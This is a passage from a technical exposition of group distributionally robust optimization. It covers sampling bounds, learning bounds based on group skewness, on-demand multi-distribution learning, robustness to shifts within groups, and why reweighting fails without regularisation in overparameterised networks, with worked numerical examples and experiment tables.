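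Zhang and colleagues show that drawing one example from every group at each step removes this problem. Each step then needs m draws, but training takes far fewer steps. In the 40-group calculation, their bound requires about 750,000 draws in total, one-fortieth as many as before.

A second remedy, from *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022), keeps one draw per step but draws each group with probability q_g, so training visits high-weight groups more often. The model step no longer needs the factor q_g, because the drawing frequency already accounts for it. The weight update divides the observed loss by q_g to compensate for groups that training rarely visits. The idea comes from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it.

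| Method | Draws per step | Draws needed for error ε, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | m² log m / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, every group at each step | m | m log m / ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues, bandit method | 1 | m log m / ε² |
| Lower bound for any method (Soma and colleagues) | any | m / ε² |

The lower bound means that no algorithm can do much better on every problem. Soma and colleagues prove it using groups whose losses are as noisy as coin tosses, where one group may have an average loss that is higher by a small amount δ. If an algorithm makes T draws in total, at least one of the m − 1 candidates for the worse group receives no more than T/(m − 1) of them. Detecting a difference of δ in a coin's bias takes about 1/δ² tosses, so the algorithm needs about m/δ² draws to reliably detect the worse group.

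Soma and colleagues also claimed an upper bound that matches the lower one, but Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which does not affect the lower bound. The proof compares the trained model with a q fixed independently of the run, but the worst group for the trained model depends on the run. Zhang and colleagues repaired the argument with a different bandit method, which adds a small constant to the divisor q_g. This makes the estimate slightly biased but much less variable. Their bound holds with high probability as well as on average, and it exceeds the lower bound by only a factor of log m.

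Soma and colleagues also tested the bandit approach by training linear models to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, with six groups defined by race and sex. Both of their algorithms converged faster than Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. On artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the advantage grew with the number of groups. For the four groups in Waterbirds or CelebA, the bound improves at most fourfold, and batches that contain every group already provide much of that improvement. The newer methods matter more for problems with hundreds of groups, such as federated learning with many clients.

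### Setting the step size

The theory also gives values for the step sizes. For the method that draws from every group, Zhang and colleagues set

$$\eta_q = \log m \, \sqrt{\frac{8}{5T\,(D^2G^2 + \log m)}}$$

where D measures the size of the parameter set, G bounds the gradient, and losses lie between 0 and 1. For two groups, 10,000 steps and D = G = 1, this is about 0.0067. With losses fixed at 0.2 and 1.0, the weight of the worse group would then take about 722 steps to reach 0.98, compared with ten steps at the step size of 0.5 used above. The formula requires someone to choose the length of training in advance. Zhang and colleagues also give a version whose step sizes shrink as training goes on, which can stop at any time but has a slightly weaker bound.

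Choosing step sizes in practice still involves tuning. Soma and colleagues searched over multiples of the theoretical values for each algorithm and got the best results when the model's step size shrank during training and the group weights' step size stayed fixed.

Work from 2026 automates a related choice, the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights near equality. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, subtract this penalty from the weighted loss:

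$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_g \Big( q_g - \frac{1}{m} \Big)^2$$

The penalty strength κ (η in the paper) determines where the weights settle, and the step size determines how fast they get there. For fixed losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights settle at 0.3 and 0.7 if κ is 2, and at 0.4 and 0.6 if κ is 4. If κ is 0.8 or less, all the weight goes to the group with the higher loss. Unlike Mohri and colleagues' penalty, which pulls the weights towards each group's share of the training data, this penalty does not depend on group size.

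The usual way to choose κ is to train a full model for each candidate value and keep the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation data. Bilevel optimization replaces this search with two nested problems. The inner problem uses group DRO to fit the model's last, linear layer to the training data, with κ and the features from the rest of the network held fixed. The outer problem adjusts κ and the features to reduce the worst-group loss on the validation data. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) describes this design and limits the inner problem to the linear layer so that it is convex.

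Shen and colleagues report that extended versions of the method predicted significantly better for the worst group in tests where both the group proportions and the distributions within minority groups changed. These versions also learn how much to guard against shifts within a group, or infer missing group labels, so the gains cannot be attributed to learning κ alone. The approach also fits the features to the validation data, so a fair test of the worst group needs more labelled examples, which may be scarce for a rare group.

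### Faster methods for regression

Because the convex bounds grow with 1/ε², cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many draws. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) uses variance reduction, which is possible when the dataset is fixed. It corrects noisy gradient estimates with occasional passes over all the data, and the amount of computation then grows with 1/ε.

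For linear regression, *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) replaces the maximum over groups with a smooth approximation, so the objective has no kinks where the worst group changes. The method then repeatedly minimises this smoothed objective within a limited region around the current solution, using curvature as well as gradients. In the theoretical version, the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic terms, so a tenfold gain in precision takes about 4.6 times as many steps. Each step takes much more computation than a gradient step because it solves a system of linear equations.

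Manoj and Patel tested the method on US survey data, predicting income from ten features for 10,200 people in 51 regions. All methods started from the ERM solution, and the target was a worst-region loss within 1% of the lowest possible.

| Method | Steps | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Patel | 1 | 0.019 |
| Smoothed gradient descent with momentum | 47 | 0.062 |
| Interior-point method | 8 | 0.066 |
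| Subgradient descent on the maximum | target not reached | – |

The method was about three times as fast as the next best, although all the successful methods finished in under a tenth of a second. The timed version leaves out the acceleration on which the theoretical rate depends, and the comparison does not include the exponentiated-gradient algorithm. On the same data, California had the highest loss under ERM, 138.1, compared with an average of 108.2. Solving the minimax problem accurately lowered California's loss by 24.3 and brought every region's loss to between about 107 and 114, but it somewhat raised the loss for lower-income states that ERM had fitted well.

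### What remains unproved for neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the convergence result does not apply to it. Averaging the parameters of two good networks can also produce a bad one. Sagawa and colleagues further departed from the theorem by training with momentum and batches. For their main comparison, they kept the model from whichever pass through the data gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, instead of an averaged model. They report that the algorithm behaves well on networks in practice, but they have no proof that it approaches the lowest worst-group loss.

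Even if the weights converge, minimising the loss under those weights may not give the minimax solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex problem with one parameter and two equally likely examples, where the minimax solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. With any fixed weights, minimising the weighted loss gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. The minimax solution may still be a point where the gradient of some weighted loss is zero, but a model that fully minimises that loss will move away from it.

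Existing theory for non-convex games guarantees less than the convex result. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, prove that their algorithm reaches a nearly stationary point, where neither player can gain much from a small gradient step. Such a point can have a much higher worst-group loss than the best model. Their result covers objectives that are linear in q, as group DRO's is, if the loss is smooth enough. In that case, the number of fresh random draws needed grows with 1/ε⁶, where ε measures how far the point is from stationary. Networks with ReLU units, such as ResNet50, do not meet the smoothness condition, and Sagawa and colleagues use a different algorithm.

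Stronger results exist only for very small models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyses group DRO for a single neuron with squared loss, which is already a non-convex problem. ResNet50, by comparison, has about 25 million parameters in dozens of layers.

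## What the guarantee covers and how much data it needs

A claim that group DRO keeps the worst group's loss low may be about the training examples, new examples from the same groups, or groups absent from the training data. For a fixed dataset, the convergence result covers only training loss, which can be low even if the model fails on new examples or new groups. On Waterbirds, a model could classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly and still do poorly on new photographs of waterbirds on land, because 56 images may represent the group poorly. Its performance on waterbirds on a city street is even less certain, because no training image shows them there.

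Mohri and colleagues proved a bound on the loss for new independent draws from the same group distributions.

### The learning bound, term by term

Let group g have n_g of the n training examples, so that its training share is p_g = n_g/n. Write L_q(θ) for the expected loss on the mixture with weights q, and L̂_q(θ) for the same weighted loss on the training data. The loss lies between 0 and B_ℓ. Choose a list of N mixtures in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every model and every mixture on the list satisfy

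$$L_q(\theta) \;\le\; \hat{L}_q(\theta) \;+\; 2\,\mathfrak{R}(q) \;+\; B_\ell \sqrt{\frac{s(q)}{2n}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

For group DRO, the finite list of mixtures only needs to contain the m single groups, because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. For other infinite sets of mixtures, the bound has one more term for the error from rounding each mixture to the nearest one on the list.

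L̂_q(θ) is the weighted loss that training reduces. 𝔑(q), the weighted Rademacher complexity, measures how flexible the class of models is. Each training example gets a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity is higher when some model in the class has losses that line up closely with those signs. A class that can match random signs closely can also fit chance patterns in the sample.

The last term is the sampling error. It depends only weakly on N and δ, which appear inside a logarithm, and it shrinks with the square root of n. Its other ingredient is the skewness, s(q), which measures how far the mixture is from the training proportions:

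$$s(q) \;=\; 1 + \sum_g \frac{(q_g - p_g)^2}{p_g} \;=\; \sum_g \frac{q_g^2}{p_g}$$

The first sum is the chi-squared divergence in Mohri and colleagues' penalty on the group weights, which they derived from this bound. Replacing one example in group g changes the weighted training loss by at most q_g B_ℓ/n_g, so an example can have more influence if it comes from a small group with a large weight. The squares of these bounds, summed over all examples, equal B_ℓ² s(q)/n, which is how the skewness s(q) enters the proof.

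When q equals the training shares, the skewness is 1 and the bound is the standard one for a single pooled sample. When q puts all its weight on group g, the skewness is 1/p_g, or n/n_g. (Mohri and colleagues print 1/n_g for this case, which does not follow from their definition.) The sampling error then becomes

$$B_\ell \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n_g}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}}$$

The total n has cancelled out. However many examples the other groups have, they do not reduce this term.

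Suppose one group has 9,900 examples and the other has 100. The table applies the bound to four mixtures of the two groups, with losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05. The third column, n/s(q), is the number of examples from a single distribution that would give the same sampling error.

| Small group's share of the mixture | Skewness | Equivalent sample size | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as in training) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.015 |
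| 10% | 1.8 | 5,500 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 25.3 | 396 | 0.074 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0.148 |

For the small group alone, the skewness is 100 and the sampling error is ten times that of the pooled distribution. Even for an equal mixture of the two groups, 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of at most 396.

Reweighting therefore cannot create information about a small group. Counting each of the 100 examples 99 times gives the group as much weight as the large one, but its average loss is still estimated from only 100 examples. To match the sampling error of the pooled data, the small group would need 10,000 examples. That means collecting 9,900 more from that group alone, or 990,000 more if new data arrives in the old proportions.

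The complexity term grows in the same way. Mohri and colleagues bound it using the VC dimension d, the largest number of data points that the models in the class can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features and an intercept has d = 10. For a loss that is either −1 or 1, their formula puts the complexity part of the bound at 0.25 for the pooled data and 2.5 for the small group. The second figure exceeds the loss's full range of 2, so the bound guarantees nothing for that group. A ten-parameter classifier can still do well with 100 examples, so the bound is more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting its size.

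Shen and colleagues use a different argument to obtain a guarantee that also depends on the size of the smallest group. They ask how much the trained model can change when one training example changes. Changing one example affects only its own group's average, and the effect is largest when that group is the smallest.

Dividing the data into finer groups increases the sampling error for each group. With m groups of equal size, each has a skewness of m, so dividing 100,000 examples into 1,000 groups leaves each with a sampling error about 32 times that of the pool. Mohri and colleagues suggest merging clients into clusters when there are very many clients. This gives each cluster more data, but the model may perform poorly on one client without this being noticed if the cluster's average is good.

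### Choosing which group to sample next

If a small group has too little data, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Multi-distribution learning studies learners that can do this during training. At each step, the learner uses the examples seen so far to choose one of the m groups, then receives a new example from it. Its final worst-group loss must be at most ε above the lowest that any model in the class can reach.

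Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked how many examples this takes. Learning each group separately takes on the order of dm/ε² examples in total. They conjectured that sampling on demand would need only about

$$\frac{d+m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. Two papers confirmed this later that year. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved it with an extra factor that is only a power of a logarithm. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, proved it with a slightly larger extra factor.

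The number of groups adds to d here instead of multiplying it because measuring a loss takes much less data than fitting a model. Estimating a fixed model's loss on one group to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, however complicated the model is, while fitting a model takes about d/ε². A learner that knew the worst mixture could fit one model to it and would need only a small sample from each group to check that model.

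Zhang, Zhan and colleagues compute that mixture with the same kind of game that group DRO uses, fitting a new model to the current mixture in each round. The algorithm reuses examples from earlier rounds and draws more from a group only when that group's weight rises well above its earlier peak. The data needed for fitting is about d/ε² times the sum of the groups' peak weights. The main step of the proof shows that this sum is at most a power of a logarithm. Without that result, the sum could be as large as m, if each group dominated the mixture in turn.

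Take 100 groups, a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 0.05, so that 1/ε² is 400. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the successive results give:

| Method | Order of examples needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each group separately | dm/ε² | 40,000,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) | (d + m)/ε² + dm/ε | 2,440,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + m/ε² | 160,040,000 |
| Zhang, Zhan and colleagues; Peng | (d + m)/ε² | 440,000 |

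A single group would already need about 400,000 examples, so the other 99 add only 40,000. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also proved a lower bound of the same order as the last row, which leaves little room for improvement. The real numbers would be larger because the logarithmic factors in these proofs can be large. The 2023 algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues needs only repeated ordinary training on weighted data, while Peng's algorithm from the same year can take exponential time.

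### What the saving requires

The reduction in sample size depends on drawing fresh examples on demand. According to Awasthi and colleagues, a dataset collected in advance still needs on the order of dm/ε² examples, because the learner cannot collect more from the group that turns out to be difficult. Most group DRO experiments use such fixed datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, sampling waterbirds on land more often only repeats the same 56 images.

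The count also doesn't reflect that some examples are harder to get than others. If the worst mixture consists entirely of one rare group, the learner has to draw most of its 400,000 examples from that group. That may not be possible if the group is, for example, patients with a rare disease, because there may not be 400,000 of them.

Collecting data one example at a time is slow, so the number of times the learner has to revise its plan matters. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) showed in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that about √m rounds of collection are enough to keep the (d + m)/ε² rate. With 100 groups, this is about 10 rounds, again ignoring logarithms, while the algorithm of Zhang, Zhan and colleagues uses on the order of 1,800.

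A few rounds already help a lot when some model fits every group perfectly, as an example adapted from their lower-bound proof shows. Suppose 89 of 100 groups need 10 examples each, 10 need 100 each, and one needs 1,000. The learner does not know which groups need more examples, and examples from one group give no information about another.

| Collection plan | Examples |
|---|---|
| One round: 1,000 from every group | 100,000 |
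| Two rounds: 100 from every group, then 1,000 from the one still unsolved | 11,000 |
| Three rounds: 10 from every group, 100 from the 11 still unsolved, 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

The saving also depends on the algorithms returning a randomised predictor, which is a collection of models with a probability for each. For each input, the predictor picks a model at random using these probabilities and gives that model's answer. The guarantee covers each group's loss averaged over these picks, so it does not cover any single model.

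Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example of how large the difference can be. There are 100 groups, each consisting of a single input, and 100 models, each wrong on exactly one input, which is different for each model. Picking a model at random for every prediction gives each group an error rate of 1%, while using the same model for every prediction gives one group an error rate of 100%.

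A developer who wants a single model from the class cannot always get this saving in data. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some problems require on the order of dm/ε² examples, which is 40 million in the example above. Combining several models into one fixed rule might avoid needing this much data, but Larsen and colleagues proved that finding or running such a rule can take an infeasible amount of computation, even when the learner knows every group's distribution exactly. Their proof makes the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems.

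The proof uses pairs of groups that contain the same inputs with opposite labels, so no predictor can have an error rate below 50% on both groups in a pair. A randomised predictor reaches 50% on all the pairs by tossing a coin for each input. To match this, a deterministic predictor has to give each label to exactly half of the inputs in every pair. Because different pairs share inputs, even deciding whether such a labelling exists is NP-hard.

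The obstacle disappears if each input has the same label probabilities in every group where it occurs. Under this condition, Larsen and colleagues turn a randomised predictor into a fixed one using about m/ε² additional examples. Their algorithm finds the frequent inputs and gives each its more likely label. For every other input, it makes one random choice and keeps it. Because each of these inputs is rare, the errors largely average out within every group.

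Photographs of birds probably meet this condition, since a picture shows the same species whatever group it belongs to. Mohri and colleagues' coin-toss example violates it because the two groups have the same input but different label probabilities. Groups defined partly by label also violate it when the labels are noisy. If annotators disagree about a comment, copies of it can end up in both the toxic and the non-toxic group, with opposite labels.

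Two papers obtain fixed predictors without extra data for related problems, in which all examples come from one population and the groups are parts of it. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) covers multicalibration, where predicted probabilities must match observed frequencies within every group. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) covers classification, and its algorithm makes each remaining random choice once for a whole cell of similar inputs. Neither result removes the obstacle for groups that have different labels for the same input.

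### Test data outside the mixtures

All of these guarantees are about mixtures of the training groups. Mohri and colleagues extend theirs to an arbitrary test distribution D by adding a penalty:

$$B_\ell \; \min_{q \in \Delta} \, \lVert D - P_q \rVert_1$$

Here P_q is the mixture of the training groups with weights q. The distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible examples, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same example. The minimum is reached at the closest mixture.

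Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients come from some mixture of the training groups and 10% are of a kind absent from the training data. The distance is 0.2, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the penalty is 0.2. A direct argument gives a penalty of 0.1, because the loss on the new 10% is at most 1. Either way, the guarantee weakens gradually as the new patients become more common.

If all the patients are new, the distance is 2 and the penalty is twice the largest possible loss, so the guarantee is vacuous. The model may still work well, because the distance ignores how similar two different examples are. A camera that takes slightly brighter photographs could put every one of them at the maximum distance from the training data while barely affecting the model's accuracy. A useful bound for a new group needs an assumption about how it resembles the old ones. Group DRO makes none, so its performance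 on unseen domains has to be measured by experiment.

### Shifts inside a group

The same limit applies when the groups are the same as in training but the data within them changes, because group DRO assumes that each P_g stays fixed. Small groups are the most likely to violate this assumption, since a few dozen examples can easily miss much of a group's variety.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, allow both levels to vary. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of distributions Q_g in which each Q_g is close to the training distribution of its group:

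$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g q_g Q_g \; : \; q \in \Delta, \;\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le r_g \Big\}, \qquad r_g = \frac{r}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

W_∞ is a form of the Wasserstein distance that limits how far any example can move. Jo and colleagues measure this movement in the features computed just before the network's last layer, and they keep labels fixed. Smaller groups get a larger limit, or radius. On Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

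Training adds one step to the usual group DRO algorithm. After drawing an example, the algorithm moves the example's features one gradient step in the direction that raises its loss, and pulls them back if they leave the allowed radius. It then updates the group weights and the model using the raised loss. For small radii, this is roughly the same as penalising the model for sensitivity to changes in the features, with the heaviest penalty on the smallest groups. If the features are fixed and the loss is convex, the algorithm has the same convergence bound as ordinary group DRO.

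To test it, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest or most atypical group in three image datasets, so that its training and test images differed:

- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in training, and all seabirds such as gulls and puffins in the test.
- In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training, and all of them wore glasses in the test.
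- In a set of coloured handwritten digits, the red images of the digits 5 to 9 were upright in training but rotated by 90 degrees in the test.

The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over three training runs, with the spread across runs for the shifted tests. The unshifted Waterbirds figures use corrected labels because the original dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, and the shifted version fixes this.

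| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, no shift | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% ± 0.3 | 95.1% | 93.7% ± 0.2 |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% ± 3.2 | 90.4% | 72.1% ± 2.0 |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% ± 8.2 | 73.6% | 71.8% ± 2.8 |

Glasses alone lowered group DRO's accuracy on blond men by almost 30 points, even though they have nothing to do with hair colour and the group's name and label stayed the same. The hierarchical method lost 18 points, 12 fewer than group DRO. On the digits, where random label flips limit accuracy to about 75%, the difference between the methods is smaller than the spread across group DRO's runs. CelebA has few blond men with glasses, and the spread across three runs does not include the uncertainty from such a small test group. I would still take the CelebA difference seriously because it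 is large.

Allowing for distribution shifts within groups was not enough without group weights. Jo and colleagues also trained against a single Wasserstein ball around the pooled data, using the same feature distance. On the shifted Waterbirds and CelebA tests, this method had much lower worst-group accuracy than the hierarchical method at every radius they tried.

The radius is hard to choose because nobody has examples of the future shift. Jo and colleagues arrange each group's training images along a line by similarity and hold out the fifth at either end as a stand-in for shifted data. For the waterbirds on land, this separates long-beaked birds from short-beaked ones. A radius chosen this way suits variation already in the training set, but it may be too small for a change like glasses if no training image in the group shows them.

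Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) similarly combine group weights with a Wasserstein distance in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, but they move the inputs themselves and penalize the distance instead of limiting it. They tested the method on US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The six groups were combinations of race and income label. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data kept the natural proportions, so the mix of people within each group differed between the two.

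Over ten runs, the worst group's accuracy was 56.1% ± 3.9 for group DRO, 61.3% ± 6.1 for Konti, Shen and colleagues' method, and 8.2% for ERM. Average accuracy over the groups also rose slightly, from 69.5% to 71.5%. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference in worst-group accuracy between the first two methods is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not decisive. Konti, Shen and colleagues tuned their method's distance penalty, which could have inflated the result, although they report worst-group accuracy above 58% at every value they tried.

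The gap was wider when the test population varied from 90% highly educated to 90% less educated. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was then about 40% to 45%, compared with 60% to 63% for the proposed method. In the main test, the best penalty for moving inputs was 0.0001, the lowest tried. A penalty this small barely limits movement, so how far an input moves depends mostly on the algorithm's 100 small steps per example. The gains therefore do not show that the method had found the right amount of shift to guard against.

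## Why large networks can lose the guarantee, and what regularisation restores

Under Mohri and colleagues' bound, a group's loss on new data is at most its training loss plus an allowance for the generalisation gap. Group DRO lowers only the training loss. Ordinary training can already bring that loss close to zero on every group if the network is overparameterised, meaning it has enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Group DRO then has almost nothing left to improve.

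A loss is never negative, so a model whose average training loss is zero has zero loss on every training example, and therefore on every group. No other model can have a lower average loss or a lower worst-group loss, so this model is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Many models may fit the training data this well. They all have zero loss under both objectives, even though some may recognise new waterbirds on land and others may miss most of them.

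Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but the effect is similar. Suppose two groups' training losses have fallen to 0.001 and 0.002, and the step size for the group weights is 0.01. Each step multiplies the ratio of the weights by e^0.00001, so doubling the ratio takes about 69,000 steps.

### The same networks with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same networks with ERM and with group DRO under different amounts of regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They used ResNet50 for the image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, and BERT, a pretrained language model, for MultiNLI. The standard runs continued until the networks converged. The second set of runs added a strong L2 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared parameters. The usual λ for ResNet50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 0.1 for CelebA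 and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The third set used early stopping, which ends training after a small number of passes through the data.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, first on the training data and then on the test data.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM: training / test | Group DRO: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% |
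| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2% / 25.0% | 85.1% / 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1% / 6.7% | 74.2% / 86.0% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9% / 65.7% | 99.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6% / 66.0% | 83.3% / 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO did no better than ERM until regularisation kept the network from fitting every training image. Regularisation without group DRO reduced worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, ERM's fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. A regularised network has to make some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they affect. Under ERM they occur mostly in small groups, where they add little to the average loss. Group DRO spreads them more evenly but slightly lowers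 average accuracy.

Waterbirds is a partial exception. With standard regularisation, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, 16.9 points higher than ERM, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues estimated a sampling error of 1.9 points for a similar ERM model, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the difference. Variation between training runs might explain part of it.

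On MultiNLI, BERT's worst-group accuracy was similar or lower with a stronger L2 penalty, while early stopping raised it by 11 points under group DRO. The right kind of regularisation therefore depends on the network and the task, and finding it requires validation data with enough examples from the small groups.

### Allowing for the larger gap in small groups

Regularisation shrinks the generalisation gaps but does not make them equal. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's gap was still far larger than the largest group's even with the strong penalty. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

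$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a tunable constant. The square root comes from learning bounds like that of Mohri and colleagues, in which the allowance for a single group also shrinks as 1/√n_g. C = 2 performed best on the Waterbirds validation set. It adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so their adjusted losses are equal only when the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. Training therefore fits the smaller group more closely to compensate for its larger generalisation gap.

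The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, which removed more than a third of the errors. On CelebA, where the gaps were already more even, it rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C to 4 on Waterbirds made the adjustment too strong, and the small groups improved at the expense of landbirds on land.

The adjustment adds to a group's loss an estimate of how much worse the model will probably do on new examples, whereas the excess-loss correction subtracts from the group's loss. The estimate depends only on group size, so it will be wrong for a small, uniform group or a large, varied one. The adjustment also cannot replace regularisation, because a model with zero loss on every training example still minimises the adjusted objective.

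### Why the weights drop out

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions group DRO reaches the same model as ERM. The one-step argument does not show this, because it leaves open which of the many perfectly fitting models training will find. Their theorem covers generalised reweighting, their name for any method that trains on a weighted sum of example losses, even if the weights change from step to step. This class includes ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO, which weights each example by its group's weight divided by the group's size.

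Take a linear model that predicts θ · x, trained by gradient descent on squared error. With weight q_i on example i, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i q_i \, (\theta \cdot x_i - y_i) \, x_i$$

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs x_i to θ. The weights change only these multiples, so the total change in θ always stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.

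Suppose there are two training examples and three parameters, all starting at zero. The first input is (1, 0, 1) with target 4, and the second is (0, 1, 1) with target 5. In any weighted sum of these inputs, the third number equals the first plus the second. Many parameter vectors fit both targets, including (4, 5, 0), but only (1, 2, 3) is also a weighted sum of the inputs. With equal weights on the examples, the first training step goes in the direction (2, 2.5, 4.5). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the direction is (3.6, 0.5, 4.1). If training continues until both losses reach zero, both weightings end at (1, 2, 3).

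The same proof works in general. If n training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, their span has n dimensions. Fitting n targets gives n equations, which have exactly one solution in that span. The weights on the examples matter only when the model cannot fit every target. A model that had to predict one number for both examples above would predict 4.5 with equal weights and 4.1 with the unequal ones.

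The theorem needs several conditions:

- The model is linear with at least as many parameters as examples, or it is a very wide, fully connected network with a smooth activation function.
- The training inputs are linearly independent. For a network, the same must hold for the gradients of its output at the start of training.
- Each example's weight settles at a fixed value above zero.
- Training uses a small step size and continues until the loss approaches zero.

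A weight that fell to zero would in effect delete its example, which changes the solution. Group DRO can keep its weights above zero because they depend on accumulated losses. If the losses shrink fast enough, their sums stay finite and the weights settle at positive values. Zhai and colleagues observed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all ended with the same parameters.

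The proof for networks relies on a very wide network changing so little during training that a model linear in its parameters approximates it throughout. The difference between the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network then has an upper bound inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

Classification is different because cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite θ. The parameters of a linear classifier keep growing, but their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why fixed weights do not change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and the copies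 do not change its distance from the boundary. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to weights that change during training. For classification, they prove this only for linear models and for wide networks with an L2 penalty.

### How much regularisation the theorem requires

A weak penalty does not change the outcome much. Zhai and colleagues consider a wide network trained on squared error by any reweighting method, with a penalty on the distance from its starting parameters. If its training loss ends below ε, its predictions differ from those of an unregularised ERM network by at most a constant times √ε, plus the small error from finite width. On the six digits, the three methods still ended at the same parameters when the penalty strength was 0.1. At a strength of 10, the training loss stayed above zero and the parameters differed.

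The penalty in this theorem makes a difference because it keeps the model from fitting the data exactly. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, also suggests that regularisation helps by moving the parameters out of the span of the inputs, but that isn't true of this penalty, which pulls them back towards their starting point, a direction that already lies in the span.

The bound applies to loss, which can remain substantial even when accuracy is high. For example, a network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 has perfect accuracy but an average cross-entropy of 0.36. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly. The theorem also does not guarantee that a strong penalty helps. With a strong penalty, the proof that the weights are useless no longer applies, but ERM's results in the table show that such a penalty can do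 harm.

### Where the theorem matches the experiments

In the standard runs, ERM and group DRO differed by 0 points on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI, which fits the theorem well. Group DRO's success with regularisation does not contradict the theorem, because those networks did not reach zero training loss. Zhai lists strong regularisation, early stopping and changes to the training set as ways to avoid the theorem's result.

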